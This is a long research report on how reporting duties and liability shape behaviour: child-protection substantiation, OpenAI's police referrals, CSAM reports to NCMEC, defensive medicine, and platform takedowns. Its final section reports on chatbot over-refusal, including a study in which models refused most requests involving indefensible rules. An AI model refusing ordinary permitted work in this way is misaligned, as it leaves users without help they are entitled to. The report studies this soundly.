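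Kohl, Jonson-Reid and Drake (2009), in *Time to Leave Substantiation Behind*, used a national sample of children whose families were investigated in 1999 and 2000. Children with substantiated cases were more likely to have another substantiated report later, but that difference disappeared after the researchers accounted for other features of the cases. Poverty and developmental problems in the child predicted later reports better than substantiation did. The researchers concluded that agencies should stop using substantiation to decide who gets services, and should keep records of every report that is not clearly mistaken or malicious.

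*Opportunities for prevention* found a similar pattern for a different outcome, later offending. Children in Australia's Northern Territory who had an unsubstantiated report before age ten had a risk closer to that of children with substantiated reports than to that of children with no report.

These results are good evidence that substantiation is a poor guide to which children need help, but weaker evidence that the unsubstantiated reports were true. Poor families come to the agencies' attention more often, and poverty could harm children in both groups whether or not anyone abused them. Hussey and colleagues also could not rule out that services helped the children with substantiated cases catch up.

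A better test would look for maltreatment directly in the unsubstantiated group. *The impact of contamination bias when replicating maltreatment effects* does this by checking whether caregivers' later answers to a standard questionnaire described maltreating the child. These answers probably miss a good deal of abuse because parents have an obvious reason to conceal it, but they don't depend on what a caseworker could prove.

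### The children whom agencies never investigated

The substantiation rate also leaves out children whom nobody reported. Sedlak, Mettenburg and colleagues (2010) tried to count them in *Fourth National Incidence Study of Child Abuse and Neglect (NIS–4)*. In 2005 and 2006, they repeated Westat's 1986 survey of professionals, with 10,791 participants in 122 counties.

The study estimated that 1.26 million children a year were demonstrably harmed by maltreatment. Agencies had investigated only 32% of these cases. Under a broader definition that included children in danger, the total was 2.9 million and agencies had investigated 43%. The true shares may be lower, because the study could not include children whose maltreatment no professional had noticed. But no investigator had checked the professionals' accounts of children whose cases never reached an agency.

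Some of the uninvestigated children may have been reported and then screened out. To estimate how many, Sedlak and colleagues asked the agencies for their screening criteria and applied them to these cases. By those criteria, the agencies would have investigated 72% of the children in the narrower group. So most had probably never been reported, unless the agencies were ignoring their own rules.

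Schools had one of the worst records, with agencies having investigated at most 20% of the maltreated children whom school staff noticed. Yet investigators in Pennsylvania dismissed nearly all of educators' allegations. These findings come from different places and years, but together they suggest that teachers miss many real cases and also report many weak ones. A harsher penalty for not reporting would mainly push them to report more. Helping them distinguish real cases from weak ones could reduce both errors, much as a better classifier does.

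### The cost to families

An investigation can harm a family that has done nothing wrong. A doctor may examine the child for injuries, and the child may fear that caseworkers will take her away. *Child protective services involvement and exclusionary school discipline* describes these risks, but also cites studies in which children showed little distress when investigators followed best practice. If the agency wrongly substantiates the report, the parent's name may go on a register that employers such as nurseries check.

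*Household, family, and child risk factors after an investigation* followed 595 children, including 164 whose families were investigated when the children were between four and eight. After adjustment for earlier differences, the investigated children were doing no better or worse than the others by age eight in behaviour, family functioning or poverty. Their mothers, however, had more symptoms of depression. These results did not depend on whether investigators substantiated the report. The investigation may have contributed to the mothers' depression, but so may whatever led someone to report the family.

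The strongest evidence on cause and effect is more favourable to investigations. *Child Maltreatment Investigations and Family Well-being* uses a regression discontinuity design, comparing children just above and just below a threshold above which an agency investigates by default. These children should be nearly identical, so a sudden difference in their outcomes probably comes from the investigation. In the two months after the report, children just above the threshold had fewer injuries and more preventive medical care. The increase in preventive care suggests that the drop in injuries wasn't simply due to frightened parents avoiding doctors.

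Two months is too short to measure lasting distrust or trauma. Still, the children seem to have benefited on average, and these were borderline cases, which an agency would drop first if it wanted fewer investigations.

In the median county that Edwards and colleagues studied, 34.5% of children could expect an investigation before they turned 18, while the median risk of a confirmed case was 9.1%. Roughly a quarter of children in a large American county therefore go through an investigation without ever having a confirmed case.

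Nationally, 53% of Black children have contact with child protection during childhood, compared with 32% of Latino children and 28% of white children, according to *What kind of “poverty” predicts CPS contact*. Sedlak and colleagues found higher rates of nearly every category of maltreatment among Black children, and more than five times as much maltreatment in poor households as in others, so the gap in contact doesn't by itself show that people report Black families on weaker grounds.

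If reporters used a lower threshold for Black families, investigators should substantiate a smaller share of those reports. *Child Protective Services Decision-Making* (Maguire-Jack, Font and Dillard, 2020) instead found that, among investigated children, Black children were more likely than white children to have a substantiated case, though the gap was much smaller after adjustment for demographic and geographic differences. But investigators may share the reporters' biases, which would hide the lower threshold. Investigated children in poorer counties were less likely to have a substantiated case, so poor neighbourhoods may receive more than their share of fruitless investigations.

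### Measuring the value of AI referrals

OpenAI's referrals to the police raise the same measurement problem. A criminal charge is a stricter test than substantiation, because prosecutors need evidence of a crime that could persuade a court beyond reasonable doubt. Police who find that a user was planning to shoot his colleagues might take him to hospital and remove his guns without ever charging him. That case would count as a failure if referrals were judged by the share that end in a charge. Threats are also hard to prove, and American investigators stopped substantiating hard-to-prove allegations when the standard rose.

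A simple count of referrals errs in the other direction. A prevented attack and a police visit to a crime novelist would each count as one referral in OpenAI's figure of over 200 in three months.

A more useful record would show whether the police confirmed a threat, suspected one but couldn't prove it, found none or never looked. It would also include what they did next and the consequences for the user, such as a search, a night in custody or a lost job. The company can't compile this record alone, because the police hold most of the information.

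Researchers would also need data on users the company did not refer. They could follow a sample of people whose conversations staff reviewed and dismissed, and compare users just above the threshold for referral with those just below it. To find missed threats, police could check after each serious attack whether the attacker had used a chatbot and whether the company had flagged the account, as OpenAI had in the Tumbler Ridge case.

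Even with full access, the numbers would be small. At its recent pace, OpenAI would make about 800 referrals a year. If 1% of those users would otherwise attack someone and referrals stopped half of them, that would prevent four attacks a year, too few to distinguish reliably from chance. Researchers would have to combine several companies' records over many years, or study more common outcomes, such as later threats and emergency psychiatric admissions.

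## What has the duty to report child abuse material done to online and AI companies?

OpenAI makes roughly 800 referrals a year over possible violence, but it sends more than 100,000 reports of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) every six months. US law requires companies to report CSAM, which makes this the closest existing test of how a duty to report misuse affects AI companies. The reports have helped police find abused children. Companies have also sent many reports that nobody can use, often because basic details are missing, and the law has given them little reason to send better ones.

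### From an image to the police

A company can detect known abuse images by checking each upload against a list of hashes, or digital fingerprints. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, its analysts check a file at least three times before they add its hash to the list, which NCMEC shares with 78 companies. Some hashing systems also recognise cropped or compressed copies. A company that uses one of these systems must set a threshold for how similar two images have to be to count as a match.

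A new image has no hash on the list, so the company needs a classifier that analyzes the image itself. This is harder than matching hashes, since a family's bath-time photo and an abuse image can both show a naked child.

Company staff may review what the software flags, or the software may file a report that no human has checked. The report goes to NCMEC through its online system, the CyberTipline. NCMEC tries to work out where the user is and passes the report to the police there. In 2025, 77% of reports involved users outside the United States. Most American reports go to regional task forces on internet crimes against children, whose officers investigate them, hand them to local police or close them.

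A mistake early in this process can do serious harm. In February 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen genitals because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video consultation. Kashmir Hill told his story in The New York Times in August 2022, calling him only Mark. His phone copied the photos to Google's servers, where a classifier flagged them, and two days later Google disabled his account. He lost his email, contacts, years of photos and, because Google ran his mobile service, his phone number.

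The San Francisco police obtained warrants for the contents of Mark's account. The investigator concluded that no crime had occurred but couldn't reach him, because his phone number and email address no longer worked. Google refused to restore the account even after Mark sent it the police report. Its process included a human reviewer, but reviewers see only the picture, not the nurse's request. Google also risked little by leaving the mistake uncorrected.

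### How many reports can the police use?

The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, and companies filed more than 99% of them. NCMEC judged that 18.8 million contained enough information for the police to act on, usually the user's details, the image and a possible location. It classed 4.5 million as informational, either because they contained too little information or because the image had gone viral and NCMEC had already received it many times. The two figures add up to more than 21.3 million, and NCMEC doesn't explain why, so a fifth is only a rough estimate of the informational share.

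That share is not a false-alarm rate, because a company can be right to report a viral picture of a real child being abused and the report will still count as informational. A report with a name, a location and a picture counts as actionable even if the police later find that the picture is legal.

More than 10% of companies' reports did not contain enough information for NCMEC to determine where the offence took place, so it could not choose a police force. NCMEC names twelve companies that left this information out of more than half of their reports. Four of them provide AI services: Amazon AI Services, Character Technologies, Invoke AI and xAI. OpenAI is not on the list.

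Many reports about AI also leave out how the user used it. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) breaks down about 330,000 AI-related reports from 2025, excluding those from Amazon AI Services. In 133,000 of them (40%), NCMEC couldn't tell how AI was involved. The largest identifiable group, more than 145,000 reports, concerned users who had altered abuse images with AI.

### OpenAI's rising count

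OpenAI's reports have increased enormously since early 2024.

| Period | Reports to NCMEC | Pieces of content reported |
|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 947 | 3,252 |
| January–June 2025 | 75,027 | 74,559 |
| January–June 2026 | 126,597 | 126,226 |

The number of reports grew 79-fold between the first two periods and another 69% by the third, whose figures come from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. Part of the first increase reflects a change in how OpenAI filed its reports, which covered more than three pieces of content on average in early 2024 and about one a year later. The amount of content still grew 23-fold. OpenAI notes that it may file several reports about the same user or image, so neither column shows the number of offenders.

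Growth in users can explain only part of this increase. ChatGPT had about four times as many weekly users in August 2025 as a year earlier, so reported content per user must have risen about sixfold. OpenAI has also pointed to more of its products accepting images and to its investment in late 2024 in its capacity to review cases. Neither cause implies that OpenAI had begun to report weaker cases. It was probably missing a great deal of reportable content when it had over 100 million weekly users and filed only 947 reports in six months.

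Wider reporting criteria could also have raised the count. OpenAI reports requests for abuse material as well as uploads, according to Briefly's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*. If OpenAI started reporting requests during this period, the count would have risen even if users' behavior had not changed. A typed request is usually a weaker tip than an upload, because the police have no image to examine.

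The REPORT Act became law in May 2024, so the timing fits, and its higher fines may have contributed. The new duties to report enticement and trafficking probably contributed less, because those offences show up mainly in conversations with children, which people seldom have through ChatGPT.

OpenAI does not publish how many of its reports NCMEC or the police confirmed. In a test, however, the images that its new image classifier flagged were about twice as likely to show abuse as those the old tool flagged. Since that likelihood can't exceed 100%, the old tool must have been wrong about roughly half of the images it flagged, if not more. OpenAI's staff may have dismissed many of the wrongly flagged images before they reached NCMEC.

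Other companies that tried the new classifier got mixed results, according to Newsroom America. Reviewers at fal, which hosts image-generation models, confirmed that 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags were previously unknown abuse material. At invideo AI, which makes video software, a quarter of flagged cases led to a ban.

In November 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would interrupt people who try to find abuse material, direct them to help and suspend their access for 24 hours. It may report repeated attempts to the authorities. If OpenAI now warns users in some cases it would once have reported, its next count of reports could fall even if users make just as many attempts.

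### Before and after the REPORT Act

The offences the Act added to the reporting duty allow a better before-and-after comparison. Online platforms filed 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking in 2023, when they had no duty to report it, and 105,877 in 2025. Reports of online enticement more than doubled between 2024 and 2025, to 1.4 million.

NCMEC considers the trafficking figure a more realistic picture of how many children are sold for sex online. That is plausible, since companies had little reason to look for such cases before. But a twelvefold increase could include many weak reports as well as good ones, and NCMEC doesn't say how many trafficked children the police identified as a result. Congress raised the fines in the same law that created the new duties, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

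The higher fines did not lead to a general surge in reports. NCMEC received more than 20 million reports in 2024, and the 2025 total would have been about 20.2 million without those from Amazon AI Services. This is only weak evidence that fines matter little, because Meta, the largest reporter, has been encrypting more private messages. Encryption prevents Meta from scanning those messages, which would have reduced the total.

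### Why the police can't tell good tips from bad

*Challenges in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and Shah, 2024) draws on 66 interviews with people at online platforms, NCMEC, police agencies and civil society groups. Officers said they waste time on reports that lead nowhere and overlook some that would have revealed ongoing abuse.

The article describes an imaginary detective reading a morning's reports. Two are about users who each posted one decades-old image, and the victims are now adults. Such reports rarely lead to anything more, but occasionally the user is abusing a child. The detective has no good way to tell which report to pursue.

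More detail in the reports would help, especially the IP address from which the user uploaded the image. Companies often leave it out. Some don't want to spend engineers' time filling in the form properly, and some have new staff who don't know what the police need. A company that files a report with most of the boxes empty has usually still met its legal duty.

Memes also waste police time. Some people share a well-known picture of a naked child as a joke, and companies must report the picture if it meets the legal definition of abuse material. The report form has a box for likely memes so that police can set those reports aside, but many companies fail to tick it. The imaginary detective spends 15 minutes closing three reports about a meme that the office sees hundreds of times a year.

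Automated reports can take the police even longer to handle. A federal appeals court ruled in 2021 that the authorities need a warrant to open a reported file if nobody at the company had looked at it, although other courts accept a hash match in place of human review. A company that skips human review saves money and spares its staff a distressing job, but an officer may then need a warrant to open a file that turns out to be the same meme.

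NCMEC can't simply tell companies what to look for or report. Another appeals court treated it as part of the government in 2016, so its instructions could turn a company's voluntary search into a warrantless government search, and a judge might exclude the evidence. According to Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System*, NCMEC therefore hesitates to put even good practice in writing. The researchers concluded that the difficulty of ranking reports is a more fundamental problem than the number of reports.

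### Amazon's million reports

Amazon AI Services filed 30,759 reports in 2024 and more than 1.1 million in 2025. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation, says nearly all of Amazon's AI-related reports came from scans of data it had collected to train its models. Amazon compared the data with hashes of known abuse images and removed the matches before training. The company told Bloomberg it deliberately used an "over-inclusive threshold", which produced "a high percentage of false positives".

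That threshold makes sense for cleaning training data. Wrongly removing a holiday photo from a collection of billions of images harms nobody, but a missed abuse image could be used to train a model. But Amazon also reported the matches to NCMEC, where a false alarm does more harm. It could have removed every loose match and reported only the close ones, or had staff check a sample first.

NCMEC told Senator Charles Grassley that "zero reports" from Amazon AI Services in 2025 were actionable (The Washington Times, 2026). Riana Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* summarises an email in which NCMEC said the reports contained neither the image nor its hash. The police therefore had nothing to follow up, even when a match was correct.

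In its defence, Amazon says it warned NCMEC in 2024 that the reports would not be actionable, because the data came from third parties. It also set up a separate channel to keep them from diluting its other reports, according to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*. The separate channel probably limited the harm to other investigations. But NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it learned of the false positives only in January 2026, after it had received more than a million reports.

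The reports also misled the public. Amazon had ticked a box marked "Generative AI" on its reports. In July 2025, The New York Times cited 485,000 AI-related reports from the first half of the year as evidence of a flood of AI-generated abuse images. Amazon had filed 380,000 of them and said that none involved an AI-generated image. Pfefferkorn found that a press release for a Senate bill had repeated the mistake. She blames both Amazon and NCMEC's form, because a company could tick the same box for a new AI-generated picture or an old photograph in its training data.

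Amazon is the clearest example so far of an AI company reporting too much for fear of missing something. The law made this safe, since Amazon risked a fine for knowingly withholding a report and almost nothing for filing a bad one. But the law did not force Amazon to report so loosely. Google and OpenAI also scan their training data under the same law, and companies other than Amazon filed only about 12,000 such reports in 2025.

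NCMEC saw "significant reporting improvements" from Amazon AI Services, Grindr and xAI in early 2026. Bloomberg had published its investigation in January, so bad publicity may have prompted improvements that the law had not. Amazon's improvement also casts some doubt on its earlier claim that it had no more information to give.

### Tips that concern no crime

Police in New Mexico testified in the state's lawsuit against Meta that many of the company's tips were "trash". In March 2026 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, responded by blaming federal law for the company's over-reporting (Hughes and Dinzeo, 2026, *Meta defends CSAM reporting practices in New Mexico trial*). He was defending his employer in court, so he had an obvious reason to blame the law. He was partly right, since a company can't lawfully ignore an illegal meme, but the law doesn't stop Meta from marking it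 as a meme.

Meta lost the case, and the penalties and remedies total $942 million, according to the New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta*. The state had accused Meta of deceiving the public about safety and designing products that exposed children to exploitation, not of sending poor tips. A company that reads the judgment will therefore worry much more about missing predators than about wasting officers' time with poor tips.

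Germany publishes a figure that is closer to a false-alarm rate. In 2024, NCMEC sent 205,728 tips to the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA), and 106,353 of them were relevant under German criminal law, according to a joint statement by the interior ministry, the BKA and the federal commissioner on child sexual abuse (BMI, BKA and UBSKM, 2025). German police could not pursue the other 48% as crimes.

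Some of those tips may have been correct under American law. The United States bans sexual images of anyone under 18, while Germany exempts some images of teenagers aged 14 or over made with the teenager's consent and kept for personal use. The 48% therefore probably overstates how often companies were wrong, but it shows how much irrelevant material German officers have to sort through.

The BKA forwarded about 16,000 cases to the German states, according to heise online's *Sexual abuse*. One case can combine many tips about the same person, so the BKA didn't necessarily drop the other 90,000 relevant tips. Its president, Holger Münch, said that officers can identify a suspect from 75% of leads. He expects this to rise to 95% if internet providers have to keep records of their customers' IP addresses for three months, so some tips that seem useless fail only because the records have been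 deleted.

Nobody has shown how many German tips end in a conviction. In September 2026 members of the far-right AfD party asked the government how many of the 106,353 relevant tips had led to investigations, searches, charges or convictions (Rupp, Jünger and colleagues, *Effiziente Strafverfolgung im digitalen Raum*).

### Children found and children missed

Most critics of the CyberTipline want to keep it. The Stanford interviewees said they were glad it existed, and one called it "worth nurturing, preserving, and securing". They agreed that it leads the police to abused children and their abusers, including some whom no teacher or doctor would have noticed.

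In 2025 NCMEC marked over 53,000 reports for urgent police attention, including those about children in immediate danger. That is about one report in 400, but it averages 145 a day. More than 800 enticement reports involved an offender who had travelled to meet a child. NCMEC also knows of at least 36 American boys who killed themselves after someone extorted money from them with sexual images. A company that recognises enticement or extortion early may save a life, which would justify a great many mistaken reports if each took only a few minutes to dismiss.

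AI has made some of these cases harder to judge. Since 2023, NCMEC has counted more than 275 identified victims in AI-generated abuse material. An image that looks artificial can therefore show a real child, and a company that dismissed every such image as fake would miss some of these victims.

When officers spend time on weak tips, they also find fewer abused children. Suppose each tip takes an officer half an hour, and one low-priority tip in 1,000 leads to a child who is still being abused. Finding that child takes 500 hours, or about three months of work. If one tip in 100 from a better set leads to such a child, the officer could find ten children in the same time. But the officer can't know which tips to start with without the details that distinguish the two sets.

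## Does liability make doctors and online platforms over-cautious?

When a chatbot refuses a harmless question, the user goes without an answer, but the refusal creates no work for the police. It is therefore more like a blood test that a doctor orders just in case, or a lawful post that a website deletes to be safe, than like a report to the authorities. Researchers have studied this caution among doctors and websites for decades, and in medicine they have compared patients who can sue with patients who can't.

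### Defensive medicine

Doctors practise defensive medicine when they make decisions to avoid a lawsuit rather than to meet the patient's needs. A doctor may order a needless scan so that nobody can accuse her of missing something, or turn away a risky patient. A chatbot's refusal is more like turning a patient away, but most of the research measures extra tests and treatments.

In theory, liability could lead doctors to do too much or too little. Kessler (1999), in *The Effects of Liability Rules on Medical Practice*, points out that health insurers pay for most tests, so an unnecessary one costs the doctor and the patient very little. But malpractice insurers pay most of the damages, and a doctor's premiums don't depend much on her own record. She can't, however, insure against the time and worry of being sued. Careful work doesn't fully protect her from this, since about five sixths of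 compensated cases show no evidence of negligence.

*Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (Kessler and McClellan, 1996) used changes in state law to measure the effect of liability. Some states had made malpractice suits less threatening, for instance by capping damages. The study covered nearly all elderly patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, who were treated in hospital for serious heart disease in 1984, 1987 and 1990. It compared the trend in states that changed their laws with the trend elsewhere.

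Reforms that directly limited liability reduced hospital spending on heart patients by 5% to 9%, while indirect reforms had no substantial effect. Deaths and serious complications hardly changed. The extra treatment doctors had given under legal pressure cost more than $500,000 for each additional patient who survived the year. Spending fell less for heart attacks than for less severe heart disease, where doctors presumably have more choice about treatment.

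Later researchers have disputed this result. *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine Revisited*, a research brief from the Cato Institute, found a similar fall in spending after the 1980s caps when it used similar statistical controls, but the fall almost disappeared with additional controls. In nine states that capped damages between 2002 and 2005, the brief found no significant change in hospital spending per Medicare patient and a 4% to 5% rise in spending on doctors' services. Doctors may have become more willing to perform risky procedures once they had less to fear from lawsuits. If so, liability had been making them withhold care, as an over-cautious chatbot withholds answers. The spending data can't confirm this, because they don't show which treatments became more common.

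A cap on damages still leaves patients free to sue. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, studied patients who couldn't sue. Active-duty members of the US military can't sue over malpractice by military doctors at hospitals on a base. Their families can sue over treatment at the same hospitals, and active-duty patients can sue over treatment at civilian hospitals.

NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) describes a study with data on nearly 12 million people from 2003 to 2013. The study compared active-duty patients on and off base, then made the same comparison for families and retirees to remove ordinary differences between the two kinds of hospital. It also examined what happened when base hospitals closed and many active-duty patients moved to hospitals they could sue.

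Both methods produced similar estimates. Patients who couldn't sue received roughly 5% less hospital care and 22% less diagnostic testing. The researchers found no sign that these patients were more likely to die or return to hospital. Frakes and Gruber call their evidence "suggestive". It may not apply outside the military, because military doctors are more likely than others to earn a salary, so they may have less to gain from ordering tests, and because soldiers are healthier than most patients.

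This is the best single study of the question, but results in the wider literature are less consistent. Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026), in *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, reviewed more than 100 findings, with funding from a hospital association that has an interest in the answer. They concluded that caps on damages for pain and suffering generally reduce the amount of treatment, except in obstetrics and diagnostic testing. In obstetrics, 10 findings showed that reforms reduced intensive procedures such as caesareans, 10 showed an increase and 30 showed no clear effect.

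The results for testing were also mixed, despite the 22% figure in the military study. A cap on damages may be too weak to change a doctor's habits, since she still has to go through the lawsuit.

Most studies in the review found that patients did no worse after a reform, but one found more deaths from medical or surgical complications after states capped damages, and another found more non-fatal safety incidents. Some of the caution that lawsuits produce is probably worth having.

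Doctors may become more cautious after a lawsuit mainly for reasons other than money. *Fear and Defensive Medicine* (Fang, Li and Xiang, 2025) linked lawsuits in a Chinese city to insurance claims. After a lawsuit, doctors rejected more high-risk patients, performed fewer operations and ordered more tests, and patients did no better. Doctors in departments that had not been sued reacted too. The reaction was similar whether the hospital won or lost, and a violent assault on a colleague had a much stronger effect than a lawsuit. The reaction disappeared within ten weeks. If a company lowers a classifier's threshold after a lawsuit, the extra flagging may last longer, because the new threshold remains until somebody changes it.

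### Why a website removes lawful posts

Under a system called notice and takedown, a video site in many countries isn't liable for a user's clip until it knows about it. If a film studio complains that the clip infringes its copyright, the site must remove it promptly or risk a lawsuit. The site often can't tell whether the user had permission or whether the clip is a lawful parody, and finding out costs more than the clip will earn.

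The site seldom pays anything for removing a lawful clip, so under the same cost formula that applies to banks, removal is cheaper even if the complaint is probably wrong. Fiala and Husovec (2022), in *Using experimental evidence to improve delegated enforcement*, add that users formally challenge fewer than 1% of removals in much of the available data, though many more than that are mistaken.

The pressure to remove too much is weaker when removals make the product worse. European law lets people ask Google to hide search results about them that are inaccurate or irrelevant, and Google contests many of these requests, even in court. Fiala and Husovec suggest that Google does this because gaps make its search engine less useful. A chatbot company has a similar reason to avoid refusing too much, since people use chatbots to get answers.

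### Tests with false complaints

In 2004 the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom tested how internet providers respond to invalid copyright complaints. It posted an 1871 text by the famous Dutch author Multatuli with ten providers, along with a notice that the work was out of copyright. The group then complained in the name of an invented copyright holder, and seven of the ten providers removed the text.

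Researchers at Oxford tried the same trick with a passage from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). A British provider removed the passage without question, while an American one first asked the complainant to declare good faith and accept the penalties for perjury, as US copyright law requires (Stanford Center for Internet and Society, 2021). Two providers are too few to prove much, but the contrast suggests that making complaints slightly riskier for the complainant can stop some bad ones.

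These tests are old and small, and they show how hosts treat bad complaints, not how common they are. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) examined real copyright notices and found that about 28% of the requests sent to Google's web search were questionable. Google was acting on 97.5% of requests at the time, according to TorrentFreak's *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are “Questionable”*. Even if every request Google rejected was questionable, it must have granted about nine in ten of the questionable ones.

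But a questionable request isn't always wrong. Fiala and Husovec note that the 28% covers basic flaws in the notices, not a full legal assessment, so some of those links may well have led to pirated films. Most of the notices came from large rights holders pursuing obvious piracy. Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* objects that Google helped pay for the research and that the sample was mostly notices to Google, so the figure may not hold for other companies.

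Interviews with 29 people and companies in the same project support the idea that liability matters, since hosts said that fear of it might lead them to remove too much. A study of parodies by Erickson and Kretschmer (2018), which Fiala and Husovec cite, also supports this idea. It found that the rate of removals depended on what the rights holders wanted and did not change when the law on parody changed.

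Other evidence suggests a much smaller problem. Bar-Ziv and Elkin-Koren (2018) examined requests for Google to remove Israeli pages from its search results. Among the requests that concerned copyright, at least 88% identified clear infringement and only 5% targeted pages that were probably lawful. But two thirds of the requests had nothing to do with copyright. Most of these came from a single sender and concerned damage to somebody's reputation. The amount of lawful material at risk therefore depends heavily on who complains. The Stanford list also warns that many of these studies come from people who want to protect free expression, and that few researchers have looked for unlawful material that hosts wrongly leave up.

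### Germany's NetzDG law

Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017 (NetzDG) required large social networks to remove some kinds of illegal content within 24 hours of a complaint, with fines of up to €50 million for systematic failures. Critics predicted that the networks would delete anything doubtful because they would have so little time to consider a post's context.

Early figures did not suggest that NetzDG had made platforms over-cautious. Facebook removed 21.2% of the content that users complained about under the law, and Twitter removed 10.8%. The Counter Extremism Project, a group that campaigns against extremist content, concluded that the law had not led to a "take down, ask later" approach and found no flood of complaints.

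Those rates rule out blanket removal, but not more limited over-caution. Facebook made NetzDG complaints hard to file and preferred to delete posts under its own rules. A network that feared fines could have tightened those rules, and the extra deletions would not appear in its NetzDG figures. *Reading between the lines and the numbers*, an analysis of the networks' first mandatory reports, found them too uninformative to base further laws on.

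The Future of Free Speech's *An Assessment of Social Media Content Removal in France, Germany, and Sweden* found that 99.7% of the deleted Facebook comments and 98.9% of the deleted YouTube comments in its German samples were legal. The study suggests that fear of NetzDG fines could be one reason they were deleted. But NetzDG didn't apply in France or Sweden, and at least 87.5% of the deleted comments there were legal too. Networks and page administrators delete spam and insults under their own rules, so deleting a legal comment isn't necessarily a mistake. The figures also don't show what share of all legal comments were deleted.

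There is some evidence that platforms remove too little. In February 2020 the Counter Extremism Project reported plainly illegal material, such as the symbols of banned organisations, to YouTube, Facebook and Instagram. It concluded that removing material only after a complaint was not enough. Large fines evidently didn't make the platforms delete all the illegal material, let alone all the material of doubtful legality.

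These figures can't isolate the law's effect because none of them shows what the same networks would have deleted without it.

### A laboratory test

Fiala and Husovec could make that kind of comparison because they set the penalties themselves. They paired 148 students at Tilburg University in the Netherlands, without mentioning websites or free speech to them. One student in each pair represented the host and had 15 seconds to decide whether a maze had a solution. "Yes" stood for removing a post and "no" for leaving it up, and each answer was right half the time. The other student represented the user who had written the post, and lost four tokens whenever the host answered "yes".

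Each time the host wrongly left a post up, the chance of losing all the earnings from that set of five rounds rose by ten percentage points, while wrong removals carried no such risk. The user could pay to protest, but this usually had no effect.

The students acting as hosts made more mistakes as they gained experience, because they learned that accuracy wasn't rewarded. They got 28% of decisions wrong in the first 15 rounds and 42% in the last 15, which is barely better than tossing a coin. Of the errors in those last 15 rounds, 72% were wrong removals.

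In another group of pairs, a user whose protest failed could pay five tokens to appeal to an outside body, which always gave the right answer. If the user won, the post went back up and the host had to compensate the user.

| Last 15 rounds | Without outside appeal | With outside appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Posts wrongly removed, share of first decisions | 30% | 19% |
| Posts wrongly left up, share of first decisions | 12% | 18% |
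| Removals that users protested | 12% | 44% |
| Final outcomes that were correct | 58% | 75% |

The hosts wrongly removed fewer posts but seem to have wrongly left more up, and the fall in their total errors was too small to be statistically significant. They became more accurate only on easy mazes, because they couldn't do better on hard ones in 15 seconds, whatever the incentive. Most of the improvement in final outcomes came from the appeals themselves, but a real appeals body would sometimes be wrong.

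The remedy also moved money from hosts to users, while their combined earnings stayed about the same. Fiala and Husovec warn that if hosts had to pay too much when they lost an appeal, they might start leaving unlawful posts up.

### How large are the effects?

In medicine the effect seems real but modest. Taking away the right to sue altogether reduced hospital care by only about 5%. The effect on testing was much larger. Patients who could sue would have had about 22% fewer tests without that right. In *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*, an interview about the military study, the research team calls the effect on American health spending "limited". Doctors have plenty of other reasons to do more, including payment for each service, patients' wishes and a desire to be thorough.

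The platform studies report more dramatic numbers than the studies of doctors, but the two aren't comparable. Seven out of ten Dutch providers removed a lawful text after a complaint, but nobody knows how many would have done so without the threat of liability, perhaps just to avoid reading the complaint. NetzDG is the closest thing to a large real-world test of heavy fines, and under it the networks left up most of what people complained about.

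Liability probably changes behaviour most when an extra precaution is easy to take and the right answer is unclear, as when a doctor considers ordering a scan or a platform considers removing a disputed video clip. An AI company loses very little by refusing a single request, so liability may affect refusals more the way it affects medical tests than the way it affects hospital care as a whole. Even a small average increase in refusals could matter a good deal to toxicologists and others who often ask about dangerous subjects.

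## Have AI companies become stricter under legal pressure?

In the few repeated measurements, chatbots' mistaken refusals have become rarer since 2025, even though lawsuits and bills have multiplied. But OpenAI has become stricter about violence, weapons and teenagers, and has made it easier for staff to report users to the police. Legal pressure and public anger over the Tumbler Ridge shooting probably both contributed to these changes, but OpenAI hasn't published the figures that would separate their effects.

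### How researchers measure over-refusal

Researchers usually measure over-refusal by writing harmless requests that look dangerous and counting how many a model refuses. XSTest, an early test, has 250 such requests, including "What is Harry Potter's criminal history?" A model that reacts only to the word "criminal" will refuse that one. OR-Bench later applied the same idea to 80,000 prompts. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) reports that OR-Bench's tests of 32 models found a rank correlation of 0.89 between safety and over-refusal. A correlation of 1 would mean that ranking the models by safety and ranking them by how many harmless requests they refused gave the same order.

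Many models of that generation had evidently become safer partly by refusing anything borderline, much as a classifier with a lower threshold flags more harmful and harmless content alike. But comparing models can't show that every company has to make that tradeoff. Developers have had years to train their models on these public prompts, so a low score today proves little.

Pattison and colleagues tested models from early 2026, including Claude 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1, on 1,290 requests for help breaking a rule, which another model had written. In most requests the rule was indefensible, for example because a landlord was using it to discriminate against families or an employer had changed it retroactively. The models refused 75.4% of the requests that involved an indefensible rule, even when a helpful answer required no dangerous knowledge. In 57.5% of cases they engaged with the reason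 the rule didn't deserve obedience, but they often still declined to help.

Each of these users wanted to break a rule, so the finding doesn't mean that chatbots refuse three quarters of harmless requests. A company might reasonably prefer its chatbot to stay out of such disputes. The rules came from clubs and landlords as well as governments, which allows a rough test of whether fear of liability caused the refusals. If it did, models should refuse more often when the rule is a law, because a company risks very little by helping someone evade a tennis club's rules.

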